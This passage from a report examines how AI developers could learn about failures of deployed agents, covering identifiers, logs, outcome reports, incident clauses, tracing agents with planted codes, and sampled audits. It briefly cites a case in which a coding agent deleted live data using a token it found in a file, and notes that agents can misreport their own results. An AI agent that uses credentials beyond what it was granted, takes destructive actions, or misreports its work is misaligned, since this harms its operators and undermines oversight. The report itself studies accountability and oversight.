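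If the coding agent in the PocketOS deletion had used such a token, Railway's log could have identified the agent. But it used an ordinary token that it found in a file, so the new kind would have helped only if Railway had stopped accepting ordinary tokens from agents. The model's developer also learns nothing from such a token unless the service passes the information on.

Most of these designs were still at the research stage in November 2026. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews many of them and counts the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules among emerging industry standards.

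### Activity logs and shared formats

Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper also proposed that both the company running an agent and the companies whose tools it uses keep activity logs. The agent company's log shows how the agent came to use a tool, and the tool company's log shows more of what the tool then did. For harms that appear late, companies may have to keep the logs long after the agent has stopped and combine logs from several agents. The paper recommends more detailed records for riskier work.

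*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every action, handover between agents and intermediate output. Its identifiers would distinguish two copies of the same agent. In the invented inhaler case, such a log would show that the first model's summary left out the supplier's note about new prescriptions. The framework notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires this logging.

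Companies can combine logs more easily if they use the same format. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does and when, and it links the steps of one job with a shared ID. Anthropic supports it in Claude Code so that customers can follow their agents' work. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a service that gives customer organisations full session transcripts with session and user IDs. The service does not cover sessions that run through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds.

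These records go to the customer, who can compare them with its own database, which may be the best place to look for failures. But the developer learns of those failures only if the customer reports them. Attendees at the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on also found it hard to collect logs from systems spread over many machines. A shared format doesn't supply missing information, because a correctly formatted log of the pharmacy's order would still show a successful purchase.

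### Outcome reports from integrators

The most direct method would be for the integrator's software to send the developer a short report after each task. It could contain the session code, the exact model version and a result, such as "completed", "reversed", "corrected by a person" or "unknown". In the pharmacy's case, the software would first report "completed", then change the result to "450 of 500 units destroyed" when the contractor's bill arrived five weeks later.

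The later correction is essential because an agent that reports its own result can be wrong, as Advani found, and so can software that checks only whether the wholesaler accepted the order. Reports should therefore come from systems that record returns, refunds, cancellations and complaints. Connecting these systems is expensive, and some results are never recorded in any system. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that reliable labels for real-world results are often late, costly or unavailable.

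Online advertising shows that companies will send outcome data to a supplier when doing so benefits them. Many shops tell Google or Meta when someone who clicked an advertisement later buys something, because the platforms use the information to find the shops more buyers. An AI developer could similarly offer better models or help diagnosing faults in return for outcome reports.

A general way for companies to report outcomes to developers is still only a proposal. OpenAI's safety identifiers and Claude Code's session codes can show who made a request and which job it belonged to, but neither has a field for the result. Companies have collected outcomes in individual projects, such as Penda Health's studies with OpenAI. Voluntary reports would be a biased sample, because companies careful enough to track their results probably make fewer mistakes than others.

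### Incident clauses in contracts

A contract could instead require the integrator to report only serious events, such as the deletion of live data or a payment to the wrong person, within a fixed number of days. EU law will require operators of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the system's provider, but not to the model's developer. A contract could require the provider to pass those reports on to the developer. European data protection law already requires a firm that processes data for another company to tell that company about a breach without undue delay.

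The developer would learn of large failures that someone had noticed and traced. The pharmacy's loss would fall below any sensible reporting threshold, and with a lower one the developer would receive too many reports about typing mistakes.

Reporting clauses are also hard to enforce, because a developer can't penalise a customer for hiding an incident the developer never hears about. Workshop attendees told Rao and colleagues that firms lack incentives to report incidents. Such a clause would work better if the developer promised not to use a report against the customer and sent back a diagnosis of what went wrong. Private contracts may contain reporting clauses, but the published terms described earlier mainly make customers responsible for checking outputs. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that rules based on disclosure by providers don't solve the problem of responsibility being divided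 among many companies.

### Reports from people outside the supply chain

A flaw report describes a fault that someone can reproduce, so it need not contain any customer's data. A researcher could show that models often misread stock quantities listed without units, and the developer could then protect every pharmacy that uses its models. Rao and colleagues use "flaw" broadly, for conditions in a system that lead to undesirable effects or policy violations.

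Many software companies accept reports of security weaknesses from outsiders. It is less clear where to report other model faults, and one workshop attendee did not know where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to a traditional vulnerability. Rao and colleagues, citing Longpre and colleagues, note that there is no central body to receive reports and no infrastructure for coordinating a response to serious flaws. A central body would help because a missing unit that causes errors in one developer's model may well cause them in others.

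Reporting takes outsiders time, and the developer needs staff to separate real faults from duplicates and mistakes. An inbox is useful only if someone reads it promptly, as the delay in reading OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal showed.

An affected third party often can't write to the developer because it doesn't know which model the agent used. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out. Suppose a wholesaler keeps receiving strange messages from an agent. An authorised body, such as a law enforcement agency or a platform's abuse team, arranges for the wholesaler's next reply to contain a distinctive code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. When the agent reads the reply, the code is included in a request to the model. The body then gives the developer the code and a narrow time window, and the developer searches its logs to find the account behind the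 agent.

This worked almost perfectly in experiments in which the agent's operator did not try to avoid detection. An operator trying to avoid detection could rewrite incoming messages to remove odd codes, so the researchers also tested signals in the content itself, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone. The agent needs that content to do its job, so the signal is hard to remove without disrupting the agent's work.

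The method can't trace an agent that has already stopped reading messages, or one whose model runs on the operator's own hardware. It also requires stored logs, so it wouldn't work under zero data retention. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can already trace individual incidents by combining records from several companies, but expect agents to cause too many incidents for that to continue.

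### Following a random sample of tasks

All of these methods depend on someone noticing a failure or on software recording it. An audit doesn't, because independent auditors would pick tasks at random, follow each one to its result, and compare what they found with the developer's records.

Suppose researchers sample 1,000 of the tasks that agents built on one developer's model completed in a month. They wait three months for bills and complaints to arrive, then ask the operators what happened and find five failures. The developer has a record of one of the five.

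| Quantity | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that fail | 5 / 1,000 = 0.5% | 0.16% to 1.2% |
| Share of failures the developer knows of | 1 / 5 = 20% | 0.5% to 72% |

The ends of the first range are the failure rates at which five failures would be surprising. A sample of 1,000 would contain five or more failures only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.16%, and five or fewer about 2.5% of the time if it were 1.2%. The second range uses the same method with only five cases.

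The second quantity is *d*, the share of its failures that the developer knows about, which no one could calculate from the developer's own records. After all this work, *d* could still be anywhere from one in 200 to almost three-quarters. To estimate it to within about ten percentage points, the auditors would need around 60 failures, which at this failure rate means following about 12,000 tasks. At half an hour each, that would take one person more than three years.

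The developer's full file can give a better estimate with less work. Suppose the agents did a million tasks that month and the developer has 600 of their failures on file. Based on the audit, about 5,000 tasks failed, with a range of roughly 1,600 to 11,600. The developer would then know of 600 / 5,000, or 12%, of the failures, with a range of 5% to 37%. This assumes that the file has no duplicates and that the developer and the auditors count the same things as failures.

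Missing answers can add more uncertainty than a small sample does. If 100 of the 1,000 operators never reply and the auditors find five failures among the other 900, the whole sample could contain between five and 105 failures, or 0.5% to 10.5%, before any sampling error. Penda's researchers reached only a minority of patients in the 2025 study, even though they had the clinics' cooperation and patients' phone numbers.

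The integrators would have to supply the list of tasks, because a developer often can't tell where one task ends and the next begins. The sample should also cover many products, since 1,000 tasks from one integrator's agent would mostly test that agent.

An audit can also find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. If an agent ranks job applicants, for example, auditors could have a qualified person read all 200 applications and check whether the agent left out a better candidate. The auditors would need permission to read the applications, though, and approvals are slow. One workshop attendee told Rao and colleagues that an organisation can take months to approve even field studies that are exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

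Auditors can also fail. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them. A study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a similar reason to be lenient.

### What was in use by late 2026

| Method | Who sends what to whom | Status in late 2026 |
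|---|---|---|
| Codes that link requests | Integrators send user or session codes to developers | In use, mainly to detect misuse |
| Agent identifiers | Agents show them to websites and services | In use by a minority of prominent agents |
| Credentials naming user and agent | Agents show them to services | Standards emerging, many designs still research |
| Activity logs in shared formats | Software sends them to the operator | In use, but not as a way to report outcomes to developers |
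| Outcome reports | Integrators would send results to developers | Proposal, apart from individual projects |
| Incident clauses | Integrators would report serious events to developers | Proposal as a general practice |
| Flaw reports | Anyone can write to a developer | In use for security, patchy for other faults |
| Tracing with planted codes | An authorised body would ask the developer to search its logs | Tested in research |
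| Sampled audits | Auditors would report failure rates to developers | Proposal; Penda's later trial is the nearest example |

The methods in regular use mostly identify users and agents or record their work. Regular reporting of results, from which the developer would have learned about the 450 spoiled boxes, is still mostly a proposal.

### Objections, and designs that answer them

Privacy is a serious objection to all these methods. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that once agents do much of a person's work, information about the agents may amount to information about the person. A pharmacy's outcome reports could reveal which medicines a small town uses.

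The 2024 paper recommends giving each party the least access it needs. Access can range in detail from totals to records without names to records with names, and in quantity from every record to a single one requested for a good reason. A developer that wants to know how often orders go wrong may need only monthly totals for each model version. Totals hide rare faults, so a developer that sees something strange would need a way to request individual records, perhaps with an independent adjudicator's approval.

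Integrators also have commercial reasons not to report outcomes. The reports would show which of an integrator's features work, which customers use them and where it loses money. The developer receiving them may be a competitor, as in the PocketOS case, where Anthropic supplied the model for Cursor while selling its own coding agent. The developer could promise to use the reports only to fix faults, but the integrator would have no good way to check.

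A neutral intermediary would answer this objection better than a promise would. Integrators would send it their results, and it would match them to the developers' session codes and give developers only totals and descriptions of repeated faults. It could also match records across developers. In the inhaler case, it might be the only party outside the software company able to connect the supplier's email, the plan and the messages to patients. But thieves and litigants would want its data, so it should delete the individual records once it has matched them.

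US aviation has had a similar system since the 1970s. Pilots and others report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The system works partly because NASA neither regulates airlines nor sells them anything.

Small integrators' main objection is cost. Workshop attendees described comprehensive monitoring as expensive, and one said that customers must want it before anyone will pay for it. A company with three engineers can't trace every order, but its software could automatically report cancellations, refunds and reopened complaints. With sampled audits, the auditors would do most of the work, and the developer could pay for the audits because it benefits from the results.

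The legal risk of knowing about problems is harder to remove through design. A developer that received 40 reports about missing units and did nothing looks much worse in court than one that received none, and an integrator may fear that its report will count as an admission. Rao and colleagues cite legal exposure as one reason companies resist transparency.

The law can protect reports without hiding the underlying facts. Under a 2005 US law, hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to approved safety organisations, and lawyers generally can't use those analyses in a lawsuit, but patients can still obtain their medical records. A similar rule for AI would protect the integrator's report but leave the order, the delivery and the bill available as evidence. Without such a rule, avoiding the information still carries some legal risk for a developer, because a court in a negligence case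 may consider what the company should have known as well as what it knew.
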